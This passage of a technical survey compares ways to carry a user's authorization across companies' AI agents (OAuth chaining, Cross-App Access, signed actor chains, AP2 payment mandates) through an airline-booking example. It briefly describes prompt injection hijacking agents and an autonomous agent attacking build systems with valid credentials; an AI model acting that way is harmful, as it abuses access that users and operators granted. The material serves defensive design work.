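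Cedar also cannot rely on the mention of Alder's agent, because it sits in the inner `act`, which Cedar may log but must not use in its decision. This is a problem for an airline that wants to enforce a rule like United's against unauthorized personal agents. To apply such a rule within the standard, Cedar would have to agree with Birch on a separate top-level claim showing that an AI assistant started the request, and would still depend on Birch to fill it in truthfully.

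### Cross-App Access

Identity chaining leaves many details open so that it can serve different uses. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) specifies these details for when a person already signs in to several services through one identity provider. The grant is called an *ID-JAG*, and the whole arrangement is called *Cross-App Access*.

Suppose Alder is a corporate customer of Birch, and its employees sign in to Birch's booking site with their Alder accounts (*single sign-on*). Birch already relies on Alder's identity provider to identify Dana, but under ordinary OAuth she would still have to visit a consent page at Birch before Alder's agent could book for her.

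Cross-App Access removes that visit. When Dana signs in at Alder, the agent receives a signed statement of her identity. It exchanges the statement at Alder's identity provider for an ID-JAG addressed to Birch's authorization server. Before issuing the ID-JAG, the identity provider checks whether Alder's administrators allow this agent to act for Dana at Birch. Birch's server then applies its own policy and may narrow or refuse the request. If it approves the request, it issues its own access token.

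The rules for an ID-JAG are stricter than those for general identity chaining. It must have exactly one audience and name the client that will use it, and Birch's server must check that this is the client presenting it. Someone who steals the grant therefore can't use it without the agent's credentials.

An ID-JAG can also contain structured *authorization details*, which give more information than a scope name can. Alder could include Dana's price ceiling there. Birch's server may alter or drop them, but it must report what it granted. Alder's agent could compare the requested details with the granted ones before booking anything.

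The draft permits an actor token in the request but does not define what the identity provider should do with it. Parecki and colleagues warn that a client could combine a valid token for a user with an unrelated actor token and so overstate what that actor may do. The draft also includes an example in which the grant lasts five minutes but the access token lasts 24 hours. With those settings, Birch could keep accepting the agent's token for most of a day after Alder had stopped issuing grants for Dana.

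McGuinness, one of the draft's authors, points out that Cross-App Access moves approval from the user's consent screen to policies set by administrators. If those policies are weak or opaque, users may no longer know which services their identity can reach. McGuinness does not think this gives identity providers new power, because an identity provider that a service trusts for single sign-on could often already sign a user in silently and click through the consent page. That argument concerns what a misbehaving identity provider could do, and it does not restore the information Dana loses. Her administrators may have approved the agent for booking travel at Birch in general, months before she asked for a refundable ticket under 1,200 euros.

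### Adoption in MCP

MCP uses Cross-App Access in an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. Carleton (*Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, 2026) announced on June 18 that the extension was stable and that its adopters included Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta. Standard MCP authorization requires an employee to log in to each server separately. With the extension, one company login connects the employee to every server that administrators have approved.

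Okta (2026), which sells identity software and leads the development of Cross-App Access, described a beta program for Anthropic's Claude that began the same day. Customers including Ramp and HubSpot could use Okta to govern Claude's access to services such as Asana, Canva and Figma. WorkOS reports that Claude's general release added Slack, Notion and Datadog, with Okta as the only identity provider supported at launch. Atlassian's MCP server also takes part, with support that Atlassian described as a private beta. Atlassian says it validates the assertion from the customer's identity provider but still issues its own access tokens.

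The extension became stable before the grant it depends on had become a standard. The May 2026 version of the grant, by Parecki and colleagues, was still a working-group draft. In all the deployments, a company's employees use an AI product to reach software that the company has connected to its own login system, a setting that suits the method well. The deployments do not test calls between agents of companies that have no such connection.

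### When two organizations share no login

Parecki and colleagues limit their method to cases where the receiving service already trusts the user's identity provider for single sign-on. Alder and Birch meet that condition only if Birch has connected its site to Alder's login system. If the two companies have never dealt with each other, Alder can still sign a correctly formatted ID-JAG, but Birch has no reason to accept it. Birch may advertise that its server supports the ID-JAG format, but that does not mean it will accept ID-JAGs from any particular issuer.

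Cedar has no login connection with Alder. Birch cannot forward the ID-JAG it received to Cedar, because the draft forbids reusing one at a different authorization server. The call to Cedar needs a new grant from an identity provider that Cedar trusts, or some other mechanism.

McGuinness argues that this provider does not have to be the user's employer. A software registry, for example, might let developers sign in with their accounts at a code-hosting platform, and the platform could issue ID-JAGs for the registry. By the same logic, Birch could issue them to Cedar if Cedar let travelers sign in with Birch accounts. But Cedar would again be relying on Birch to report accurately what Dana wanted.

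The draft is more flexible about the software that makes the request. In one example, an email program that has not registered with either server uses an ID-JAG to reach a calendar service. The calendar service has chosen to accept unregistered programs but still trusts the identity provider that issued the grant. Cedar could likewise accept an agent it had never seen before if it trusted whoever vouched for the passenger.

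If no such provider exists, the agent can fall back on ordinary OAuth. In the draft's example, an AI agent calling an outside tool tries an ID-JAG first and otherwise sends the user to the tool's own authorization server to log in and approve access. Dana would do this at Cedar, much as she does when an A2A task pauses for authorization. Alder and Cedar need no relationship with each other, and Cedar gets the approval from Dana herself. However, she needs a way to identify herself to Cedar, and she has to be available when the agent needs her approval.

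### Continuing a chain through the same identity provider

Even when all the services trust Alder's identity provider, an ID-JAG covers only one hop. Suppose Birch's agent has to send Dana's receipt to an expense service run by another company, which Alder's staff also use with their Alder accounts. The expense service will not accept the agent's access token for Birch. The agent also lacks the proof of Dana's login needed to request an ID-JAG, and Dana may no longer be at her computer.

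McGuinness and Parecki (2026), in *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose a way for Birch's agent to go back to Alder's identity provider:

1. Alder's identity provider issues the first ID-JAG, for Birch, and includes a random reference called a *handle*. It also records which programs may continue the chain and what authority they may obtain.
2. Birch's authorization server links the handle to the access token it issues.
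3. Alder's agent calls Birch's agent with that token.
4. Birch's agent exchanges the token at Birch's authorization server for an *Identity Continuation Assertion*. This signed statement confirms that Birch accepted the earlier grant and that the authorization is still active.
5. Birch's agent presents the assertion to Alder's identity provider and asks for access to the expense service. The provider checks its record and its current policy, and then issues a new ID-JAG.
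6. Birch's agent trades the new ID-JAG for an access token at the expense service.

The assertion should last no more than five minutes, and only the holder of the right private key can use it. It names neither Dana nor the service that Birch's agent is trying to reach. McGuinness (2026) explains in the proposal's June version that each service may use a different identifier for the same user, and only the identity provider can match these identifiers. The provider therefore has to issue each new grant itself.

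This gives the expense service much better evidence than Cedar gets through identity chaining, because the grant it receives comes directly from Alder's identity provider, which has checked the request against limits it recorded at the start. Alder can also stop the chain by refusing the next grant, although access tokens that services have already issued stay valid until they expire. By default, a chain depends on Dana's login session at Alder, but Alder can allow *durable* chains, which can continue after she logs out.

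How well the limits work depends on Alder's record of them. The scopes in Birch's access token do not automatically restrict what its agent can get from the expense service, so if Alder's policy allows the agent to read all of Dana's expense reports, it could request that access while handling a single receipt. Alder also has to trust Birch's server to confirm the earlier authorization only while it is still active. According to the June version, a compromised server in that position could request further grants, but only within the limits the identity provider had recorded.

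The proposal is an early draft that shares two authors with the ID-JAG draft, and it still requires every receiving service to trust the same identity provider. For Cedar to use it, the airline would have to accept Alder's identity provider as a source of passenger identities. It would have to do the same for every other employer whose staff book this way, either one at a time or through a federation that vouches for many at once.

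## Trusting each hop or verifying the user's authorization end to end

Under *hop-by-hop trust*, each organization checks only the one that called it, and relies on that caller having checked its own caller. When Birch's agent asks Cedar for a ticket, Cedar checks only that Birch sent the request. Under *end-to-end verification*, the request also contains signed grants from earlier in the delegation chain, and Cedar checks them itself to trace the authorization back to Dana. OAuth identity chaining is hop-by-hop, because Birch's server replaces Alder's grant with its own.

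### The same booking under each design

Suppose Birch's agent has found Dana a refundable seat for 1,150 euros. In the hop-by-hop version, Birch checks the token it got from Alder's agent, then sends Cedar its own signed token naming Dana as the passenger. Cedar needs only Birch's public key to verify it. As with identity chaining, Cedar couldn't tell if Birch had invented the request or raised the price ceiling. Cedar learns Dana's name, which it needs for the ticket anyway, but doesn't have to learn that Alder is involved.

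In the end-to-end version, Alder's server signs a grant that lets Alder's agent buy Dana one refundable fare for up to 1,200 euros. Alder's agent adds a signed record passing that authority to Birch's agent, which signs the request for the 1,150-euro seat. Cedar receives all three, verifies the signatures and checks that no step permits more than the step before it. Narrowing authority along the chain is called *attenuation*. Without Alder's key, Birch can't raise or remove the 1,200-euro limit, because changing the grant would invalidate Alder's signature.

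According to *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026), separate signatures expose impersonation and tampering but do not let an outsider reconstruct the sequence of steps. Each record therefore has to include a short fingerprint of the previous one, called a *hash*, which changes if the data changes. Birch then can't pass off a record from one client's job as part of another's.

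Birch could still use Dana's grant to buy one seat at Cedar and another at a rival airline, and each airline would receive a valid chain within the ceiling. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that a valid token in their scheme does not prove that no parallel token exists. Signatures also don't hide Dana's passport number from Birch. To hide it, Alder would have to encrypt the number with Cedar's public key.

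| | Hop-by-hop trust | End-to-end verification |
|---|---|---|
| What Birch sends Cedar | Its own token and the booking request | The same, plus signed grants from Alder's side |
| Keys Cedar needs | Birch's | Birch's and Alder's, and a reason to believe that Alder's key belongs to Alder |
| What a dishonest Birch can alter | Dana's identity, her limits, and whether she asked at all | Its own choices within her limits, such as which seat to buy |
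| What a dishonest Birch can omit | Everything that came from Alder | Other uses of the same grant, or the whole chain if Cedar also accepts bookings under Birch's standing authority |
| What Cedar learns | Dana's name | Dana's name, her employer, her limits and the path of the request |

### Nine requirements

Reece's problem statement, an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted, lists nine requirements for authority that crosses organizations, and a tenth on human approval at the moment of action. It endorses no design. Applied to Cedar's two options, the nine come out as follows:

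| Requirement | Hop-by-hop trust | End-to-end verification |
|---|---|---|
| R1: No hop passes on more authority than it received, and the recipient can verify this | No, Cedar sees only Birch's grant | Yes, if Cedar can compare the permissions at each step |
| R2: The recipient can verify another organization's authority without an agreement made for that interaction | No, Cedar never verifies Alder's authority | Partly, because something must first tie Alder's key to the real company |
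| R3: The decision needs no live call to the originating organization | Yes | Yes, with stored keys and revocation data |
| R4: The caller proves that it holds the key its authority is tied to | Yes, with key binding | Yes, with key binding |
| R5: Agents along the way cannot change whom the request is for | No | Yes, if Alder's signature covers an identifier for Dana that Cedar can use |
| R6: Both the agent's authority and the user's own entitlements limit the action | Partly, because Cedar takes the user's identity from Birch | Yes, if Cedar knows what Dana is entitled to |
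| R7: The recipient can verify revocations offline and knows how old its information is | Only for Birch's own authority | Yes, if Alder publishes signed revocation data |
| R8: Tamper-evident records from each company combine into one account | No, unless the companies add such records | Yes, if the companies keep their records |
| R9: The method works with existing formats and protocols | Yes | Possibly, though current proposals use different formats |

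The end-to-end column lists many conditions, and according to Reece, no widely deployed mechanism satisfies all of them. The condition on R2 is the least technical. Cedar's software can download a key from Alder's website, but the download doesn't prove that the website belongs to the company Dana works for. Reece treats confirming this as something Cedar has to do only once, since Alder can later use its old key to vouch for a new one.

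### Checking without a call home

Cedar could ask Alder about each booking as it arrives and get a current answer. Reece lists three drawbacks: the call adds delay, Cedar can't sell anything while Alder's servers are down, and Alder learns each time and place its authority is used. R3 therefore calls for decisions based on stored information. But stored information goes out of date, so relying on it conflicts with the timely revocation in R7.

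Suppose Alder publishes a signed list of withdrawn grants every hour, and Cedar downloads it at 10:00. Dana cancels her trip at 10:05. At 10:40 Birch's agent presents her grant, every signature verifies, and Cedar, still using the 10:00 list, sells the ticket. Alder could publish the list every five minutes, but Cedar would have to fetch it twelve times as often. Alder could instead issue grants that expire after five minutes, but whenever a booking took longer, Birch would have to get a new grant. Birch would then be contacting Alder during the booking, rather than Cedar doing so.

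Reece does not claim to remove this conflict. The draft requires a maximum age for revocation data, shorter for actions with more serious consequences, and a refusal when the data is older. Cedar might accept an hour-old list to hold a seat but require one no more than five minutes old to sell a nonrefundable ticket. An outage at Alder can therefore block sales to its travelers even when nobody has revoked anything.

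Revocation can also remove too much access. If Alder withdraws Dana's grant, Birch's agent should still be able to book for other clients. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme, VERA, that removes one link from the graph of delegations. A shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent path of authorization to it is still valid.

### Actor chains with signed steps

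Prasad and colleagues extend OAuth token exchange to preserve a request's history through each exchange. Their draft's six profiles combine two kinds of evidence with three levels of disclosure. In *declared* profiles, the authorization server asserts who took part. In *verified* profiles, each agent also signs a *step proof*. Both kinds of profile can show the recipient the whole chain of actors, a selected part of it, or only the current actor.

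With a verified profile and full disclosure, Dana's booking would go like this:

1. Alder's authorization server creates a random identifier for the job and a random starting value. Alder's agent signs a step proof that contains both, along with the user's identifier and the next recipient, Birch.
2. Alder's server checks the proof and issues a token. The token includes a *commitment*, a signed record with a hash that depends on the starting value and the proof.
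3. Alder's agent trades this token at Birch's server for one that Birch's agent accepts. Birch's server must leave the job identifier and the commitment unchanged.
4. Birch's agent signs its own step proof, which lists Alder's agent and itself, includes the hash from the earlier commitment, and names Cedar as the next recipient.
5. Birch's server checks the proof, updates the commitment and issues a token for Cedar.
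6. Birch's agent trades that token at Cedar's server for a local one, and Cedar's agent reads the chain.

Here, unlike in plain token exchange, Cedar is allowed to base its decision on earlier actors, so an airline could enforce a rule against unauthorized AI assistants.

However, the token contains only a hash of Alder's step proof. Prasad and colleagues note that a verifier needs the stored original to establish what the proof contained. They also don't promise to block every false token that an agent and its authorization server produce together. Birch runs both, so it could invent a chain that begins at Alder. Cedar might then sell the ticket and discover the fraud only when Birch failed to produce Alder's proof. Checking proofs afterward deters a business that expects an audit, but it doesn't stop the sale, and it's impossible if nobody keeps the proofs. *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs*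 (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a token claim for a chain of signed proofs, which recipients check against keys they obtained through existing trust relationships. Cedar could then check Alder's part before selling the ticket, provided it had the key of Alder's agent.

The draft handles the user's identity less well. When Birch's server translates Dana's identifier into "traveler 48213", the commitment does not bind the two identifiers. The draft leaves that link to the servers' policies and records, so it does not fully meet R5.

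The profiles that hide part of the chain suit companies that do not want to expose how they work. In one example from the draft, a bank passes wire payments through services for sanctions screening, fraud scoring and limit checks. Each service needs to know only its caller, so the bank uses the profile that shows only the current actor. In another example, the reviewers of a planned acquisition may not learn who else took part, but the chief executive sees more of the chain. The server chooses what each recipient sees, and the commitments continue even when part of the chain is hidden, so that it can be investigated later.

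For Dana's trip, Cedar would see only Birch's agent under the bank's profile, so it would have to treat the earlier actors as unknown and could not apply a rule about them. Each agent also signs only the part of the chain it was allowed to see, so reconstructing a hidden chain can require the servers' records.

### Credentials that reveal part of the evidence

Diaconu, Yannuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain AuthZ Information sharing for Agents*, start from verifiable credentials instead. An agent's home organization signs a credential that lists the agent's permissions, whether it may delegate them, to which domains, and through how many further hops. Cedar would check a booking in four steps:

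1. Cedar's authorization server fetches the file at the web address that identifies Birch's agent. The file contains the agent's credential and the keys for checking it.
2. The server verifies the signature and confirms that the issuing domain is on a list that Cedar's administrators have configured.
3. It checks the delegation record from Alder's agent. The record names both agents and their domains, the permissions granted, the time and the expiry date, and it includes a hash that links it to any earlier records.
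4. It works out what Birch's agent may do and applies the result to the request.

The result in step 4 is the intersection of four sets of permissions: what Alder's agent may delegate, what Birch's agent may do in its own right, what Alder's agent granted for this job, and what Cedar allows for requests from outside. Suppose the spending limits in these sets are 2,000, 10,000, 1,200 and 5,000 euros. Birch's agent may then spend up to 1,200 euros, the lowest of the four. It can no longer use its own 10,000-euro limit to spend more, as long as Cedar applies this rule to every booking and all four limits mean the same thing.

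*Selective disclosure* lets an agent show some claims in a credential and withhold others. In SD-JWT, the format Diaconu and colleagues mention, the issuer hashes each claim that can be withheld together with a random value, so that nobody can guess the claim from its hash, and then signs the hashes. To reveal a claim, the agent sends it with its random value, and the recipient recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. Birch could show Cedar that Alder had authorized a refundable fare without revealing Dana's department.

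Birch could also use this feature to conceal her spending ceiling. Alder can prevent that by issuing the credential with the ceiling permanently visible. If Alder doesn't, Cedar has to refuse any grant that shows no ceiling. Prasad and colleagues state the general rule that a verifier must demand whatever information its decision requires. Selective disclosure also hides nothing if an agent publishes the full credential in its public file.

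The two drafts give opposite instructions for limits that a recipient does not recognize. Diaconu and colleagues advise recipients to ignore unfamiliar claims and log them. If Alder expressed "refundable only" as a custom claim, Cedar could ignore it and sell a nonrefundable seat. Under Prasad and colleagues' rules, if a server at a domain boundary does not understand a restriction on a request's target, it must keep the restriction in force or reject the exchange. That protects Dana better, but a harmless unfamiliar field could block a legitimate booking.

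The method also works only for domains on the server's configured list. Diaconu and colleagues forbid servers to trust a domain merely because its signature verifies. Cedar would therefore need an entry for Alder and for every other employer whose credentials it wanted to accept.

### Transaction tokens across domains

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) defines a short-lived token that keeps the user's identity and the details of a request intact as the request passes between services in one trust domain. *Cross-domain Transaction Tokens* (Liu and Ni, 2026) describes two ways to continue such a token in another domain.

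The longer version follows the steps of identity chaining, but Alder's agent starts with its transaction token. Alder's server copies the transaction's identifier, its context and the list of programs that have handled it into the grant, and Birch's server copies them into its access token. Birch's agent then trades that access token for a local transaction token at Birch's token service. In the shorter version, Alder's agent hands the grant directly to Birch's agent, which takes it to the token service. According to Liu and Ni, this cuts the round trips between domains from three to one, but Birch's token service has to trust Alder's server directly.

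Both versions still rely on hop-by-hop trust, because Birch's side signs a new token containing the claims it copies. Alder's server may also remove claims from the grant to hide its internal systems. Keeping the transaction identifier unchanged is recommended but not required. If Alder, Birch and Cedar all do this, they can match their log entries after a mistake, which partly meets R8.

### Tests of speed and resistance to attack

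Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, built and tested an end-to-end scheme that uses a single token that grows with each handoff. The person or system that starts the job signs an opening block that sets the permissions, budget, expiry time and maximum number of handoffs. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block naming the next agent and narrowing the permissions, which it can do without contacting the issuer. Verification fails if any block widens what the previous one allowed. *InterSAGE* (2026) distinguishes this approach, in which narrowing is part of the credential's structure, from schemes that check for narrowing only at run time.

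Each handoff added 340 to 380 bytes to Prakash's token, and checking a token with five handoffs took less than a millisecond. In a deployment of several agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the scheme added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086 percent of the total time. It rejected all 600 attacks that Prakash tried. Only the chained tokens caught attempts to exceed the permitted number of handoffs or evade the audit record.

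Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, compared three ways to record that one organization delegated a job to another, to see what happens after someone steals a signing key. In two of them, only the receiving organization signs the record. A thief with Birch's key could create a false record that Alder had delegated a job to Birch, and a verifier would accept it. In the third, both organizations sign, so the thief would need Alder's key too, and the verifier rejected the false record.

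In a live test with A2A, an MCP tool and a local language model, all 30 legitimate tasks passed, taking 813.1 milliseconds on average, compared with 770.8 without the evidence. Across three Amazon data center zones, creating the records took 3.651 milliseconds on average and full verification took 5.015. Liu and Yu tested their verifier against fixed sets of attacks and did not prove it secure. They also assume somebody controls which organizations' keys enter the verifier's registry, and say the scheme does not protect an open system where attackers can enroll themselves.

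Verifying authorization end to end adds very little computing time compared with the time a language model takes to answer, so computing time is unlikely to be the reason if companies stay with hop-by-hop trust. Collecting trustworthy keys and agreeing on what permissions mean are much larger obstacles.

### The case for trusting each hop

Airlines have long sold tickets through travel agencies without checking what each passenger told the agency, and there are good reasons to keep doing so when AI agents handle the booking. If Cedar sees that Dana would pay up to 1,200 euros, it could raise a 1,050-euro fare to 1,199. Birch would also reveal its client list to a company that could approach those clients directly.

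Hop-by-hop trust is also simpler, because Cedar maintains one relationship with each agency instead of one with every employer the agency serves. Responsibility is easy to follow too. If Birch buys the wrong ticket, Cedar bills Birch, and Birch settles the matter with Alder. Under end-to-end verification, Cedar receives Dana's limits, so it may have to explain why it sold a ticket that broke them.

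Better cryptography can address much of the privacy objection. Selective disclosure can hide Dana's employer from Cedar's agents, although a verifier still has to recognize some issuer. But selective disclosure can only reveal a claim or withhold it, so it can't show that a fare is below a hidden ceiling. A *zero-knowledge proof* could show this, because it proves that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Fernández-Fernández, 2026) applies this technique to agents' requests.

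The argument from responsibility is weakest when someone steals Birch's signing key and books travel in the names of Birch's clients. A contract would settle who pays afterward, but requiring a signature from Alder would prevent the purchases in Dana's name.

Prasad and colleagues suggest requiring stronger evidence for actions with greater impact. For example, Cedar could sell cheap refundable fares on Birch's word alone, because a mistake costs little to reverse, and require a signature from Alder for expensive or nonrefundable ones.

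### Who took part and what the user meant

The ticket can be wrong even if every signature in an end-to-end chain is genuine. Dana typed a sentence, and the model in Alder's agent turned it into the limits that Alder's server signed. If the model wrote 12,000 euros instead of 1,200, Birch and Cedar would both verify a ticket with the wrong limit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that the choice of permissions may depend on a model, while cryptography only keeps later steps from expanding them.

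A chain also provides little evidence that a particular action is right. Fernández-Fernández argues that authentication and delegation are not enough to establish that a specific request is authorized, because authorization also depends on the policy and the circumstances. Diaconu and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that attacked several technology companies' software-building systems over several days in 2026, holding valid credentials throughout. One target escaped because a code review step detected the injected instructions and did not follow them.

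Birch could also bypass the chain by using its agent's standing authority at Cedar. Reece's requirements assume that the agent can use only the authority in the chain. To prevent the bypass, Cedar would have to refuse standing authority for requests that began with an AI agent.

A more direct remedy for the misread limit is for Dana to review the exact terms and sign them herself. Payment mandates work this way, but version 0.2 of AP2, a protocol for such mandates, excludes delegation from one agent to another (*PCM*, 2026).

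## Payment mandates signed by the user

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is an open standard for purchases that AI agents make. It is the most developed attempt so far to carry one person's authorization through several companies. To pay, an agent needs a *mandate*, a signed record of what the user authorized that others can check later. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, extended mandates to purchases an agent makes after the user has left.

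AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent *prompt injection*, in which text planted in a web page or message takes control of the agent that reads it. The protocol therefore treats every agent as a possible attacker and leaves all checking to ordinary, predictable software.

### Who signs and who checks

Suppose for now that Alder's agent buys Dana's ticket directly from Cedar, without Birch, using her company card. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles. Alder's agent is the *shopping agent* and Cedar is the *merchant*. The *credential provider* is the wallet service that holds the card, and the *merchant payment processor* handles Cedar's card payments. The *trusted surface* is a screen, perhaps in Dana's wallet app, that shows her the terms and gets her consent, and no language model may operate it.

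AP2 has two types of mandate. A *Checkout Mandate* authorizes the purchase of particular goods, and Cedar checks it. A *Payment Mandate* authorizes the payment, and the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network check it. If Dana is present, the purchase goes like this:

1. Cedar signs an offer containing the fare and its price.
2. Alder's agent drafts both mandates and puts a hash of Cedar's offer in each, so that neither works for a different ticket.
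3. The trusted surface shows Dana the drafts. She approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to Cedar. Cedar confirms that the mandate matches its offer and passes the token to its processor.
6. The processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase. Cedar and the processor each return a signed receipt.

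A mandate for one specific offer is *closed*. If Dana wants the agent to buy later, when a suitable fare appears, she approves *open* mandates instead, which contain her limits and the public key of Alder's agent. She doesn't need to be present for the purchase. When the agent finds a seat, it writes closed mandates, signs them with its own key and sends each one with the open mandate that authorizes it. The recipients check that Dana approved this key and that the purchase is within her limits.

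AP2 permits two ways of signing a mandate for Dana. In the first, the trusted surface signs with a credential that an outside issuer, such as her bank, has given her. Cedar and the credential provider then have to trust only that issuer, whichever agent she uses. In the second, the company that provides the agent shows Dana the terms and signs with its own key rather than one of Dana's. The mandate then proves only that this company vouches for her consent, so everyone who checks it has to decide whether to trust the company.

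### Dana's limits as fields

Dana's open Payment Mandate might look like this:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "EUR", "max": 120000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [ { "id": "cedar", "name": "Cedar" } ] },
    { "type": "payment.reference", "conditional_transaction_id": "A4wG4B..." }
  ],
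  "cnf": { "jwk": { "kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256", "x": "...", "y": "..." } },
  "exp": 1796515199
}
```

The `vct` field gives the type of mandate, `cnf` contains the agent's public key, and `payment.reference` links the mandate to Dana's open Checkout Mandate. The maximum is in cents, so 120000 means 1,200 euros. The documentation requires a whole number of cents, but its example has a maximum of 100.50. A developer who followed the example and wrote 1200 would set Dana's limit at 12 euros. The currency must also match, so the credential provider would refuse a fare of 900 US dollars even though it costs less than her limit.

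| What Dana wants | Field | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Spend at most 1,200 euros | `payment.amount_range` | Credential provider, payment processor, and card network if involved |
| Pay only Cedar | `payment.allowed_payees` | The same |
| Buy only from Cedar | `checkout.allowed_merchants` | Cedar |
| Buy only certain fares | `checkout.line_items` | Cedar |
| Let the permission end tonight | `exp` in both open mandates | Everyone who receives the mandate |
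| Buy only refundable fares | No standard field | Nobody |
| Give her passport number only to the airline | No standard field | Nobody |

A price limit alone doesn't stop the agent from buying two seats at 1,150 euros each. AP2 forbids the agent from reusing an open mandate unless it has received a receipt rejecting the previous purchase. But that rule relies on software on the agent's side. The credential provider may also refuse overlapping purchases, though AP2 doesn't require it to. For repeat purchases, Dana can also set a limit on total spending in the `payment.budget` field.

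### Who rejects a 1,350-euro fare

Suppose Dana has left and a misleading listing leads Alder's agent to choose a fare of 1,350 euros. Cedar signs the offer as usual. The agent signs a closed Payment Mandate for 135000 cents and sends it to the credential provider along with Dana's open mandate. The credential provider compares 135000 with 120000, refuses, and returns a signed receipt containing an error. Cedar never gets a payment token, so it cannot charge the card.

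Cedar doesn't make this comparison itself, because the price limit is in the Payment Mandate and Cedar checks only the Checkout Mandate. This helps hide Dana's limit from Cedar, although an airline that processes its own payments would see it.

If Dana is present, the trusted surface shows her the 1,350-euro price, and she can refuse it or decide to pay more than she had planned. There is no open mandate in this case, and no software compares the price with 1,200 euros.

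### Expressing "refundable only"

AP2 has no standard field for refundability, but Alder's agent could require it indirectly through `checkout.line_items`, which lists the identifiers of acceptable items. The agent could list all of Cedar's refundable fares, but it would have to collect them before Dana left, and a refundable fare that Cedar added later would not qualify. The list must also cover everything in the purchase, so the check would fail if the purchase included an unlisted seat reservation.

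Airlines could instead define a new constraint for refundable fares. They would have to give it a unique name, specify its fields and write an exact rule for evaluating it. If Cedar's software didn't recognize the constraint, AP2 would require it to treat the check as failed. Cedar could then return the error `unresolved_constraint`, and Alder's agent could ask Dana to approve the exact ticket. By contrast, drafts for delegation between agents give conflicting instructions on how to handle unfamiliar limits.

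Even with such a constraint, the seller would be checking its own sale, because refundability belongs in the Checkout Mandate, which Cedar verifies. Cedar earns money if the sale goes through, while the wallet service that checks the price has less of a conflict of interest. If Cedar ignored the constraint, its signed offer and Dana's mandate would show the mismatch in a dispute.

### When Birch stands between Alder and Cedar

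Birch could act as the merchant and sell Dana the trip. Her mandates would name Birch as the permitted seller, and Birch would buy the ticket from Cedar under its standing authority. The credential provider would still block a charge of 1,350 euros. But Cedar would receive no mandate, so it couldn't check what Dana had authorized. Birch could describe a seat as refundable, charge her 1,200 euros, and buy a nonrefundable one for 900.

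*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a similar arrangement, which it calls a marketplace. The user approves a purchase from one visible company, while hidden sellers may supply the goods, the price and the facts needed in a dispute. Birch also risks being left with a ticket it can't charge Dana for if it buys the 1,350-euro ticket before charging her card. The companies' contracts have to settle who bears that loss.

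Birch's agent could act as the shopping agent instead, but only if Dana is still available to approve new mandates containing its key. Her existing open mandates contain the key of Alder's agent, so Birch's agent cannot sign valid closed mandates under them, and AP2 doesn't yet cover delegation between agents.

Birch could also just carry messages, passing Cedar's signed offer to Alder's agent and bringing back the signed mandates. Cedar could then check Dana's authorization directly, and Birch could not alter it. AP2 doesn't describe this arrangement, though its signatures would still verify. But Alder's agent would have to stay involved until the final purchase, and Cedar would charge Dana's card instead of billing Birch, which many travel agencies might not want.

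### What the card networks' schemes prove

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol deals mainly with the agent's identity. According to the payments writer David G.W. Birch in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (2026), the protocol and Visa's Agent Directory together help merchants tell verified agents from other automated traffic. Mastercard's Agent Pay accepts only registered agents and gives them *network tokens*, which stand in for the card number. According to the Legal Context Protocol website, merchants can receive the accompanying security codes through ordinary card payment fields, without writing new code.

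Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent to record the user's consent. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for login standards, Verifiable Intent follows a biometric check by combining the user's verified identity, their instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* labels the specification a version 0.1 draft. When the user is absent, the record is meant to give the merchant enough information to decide whether to ask for confirmation, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*.

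| Scheme | The agent's identity | The user's consent | The exact purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | Yes, through registration | Needs a record such as Verifiable Intent | Needs a record such as Verifiable Intent |
| Verifiable Intent | Not its main purpose | Yes | Yes |
| AP2 | Only that the agent holds the approved key | Yes | Yes |

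These schemes can work together. According to Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, AP2 standardizes how people define and communicate consent, and Verifiable Intent standardizes how others verify that consent as evidence. AP2 lets each merchant decide which agents to deal with, and the card networks' registers could help with that decision.

David Birch welcomes the networks' schemes but doubts that they go far enough. In his view, registering an agent with a network does not by itself provide portable, legally recognized proof of whom the agent represents and what that person or company authorized. Dana, for example, is spending Alder's money. Her signature can prove that she agreed to the trip, but someone still has to confirm that Alder lets her use the card for it.

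### Governance and deployment in late 2026

Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, as announced on April 28, 2026 (PPC Land, *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, 2026). A FIDO working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is developing payment specifications from the two contributions. The two networks therefore have a large say in how far their schemes converge.

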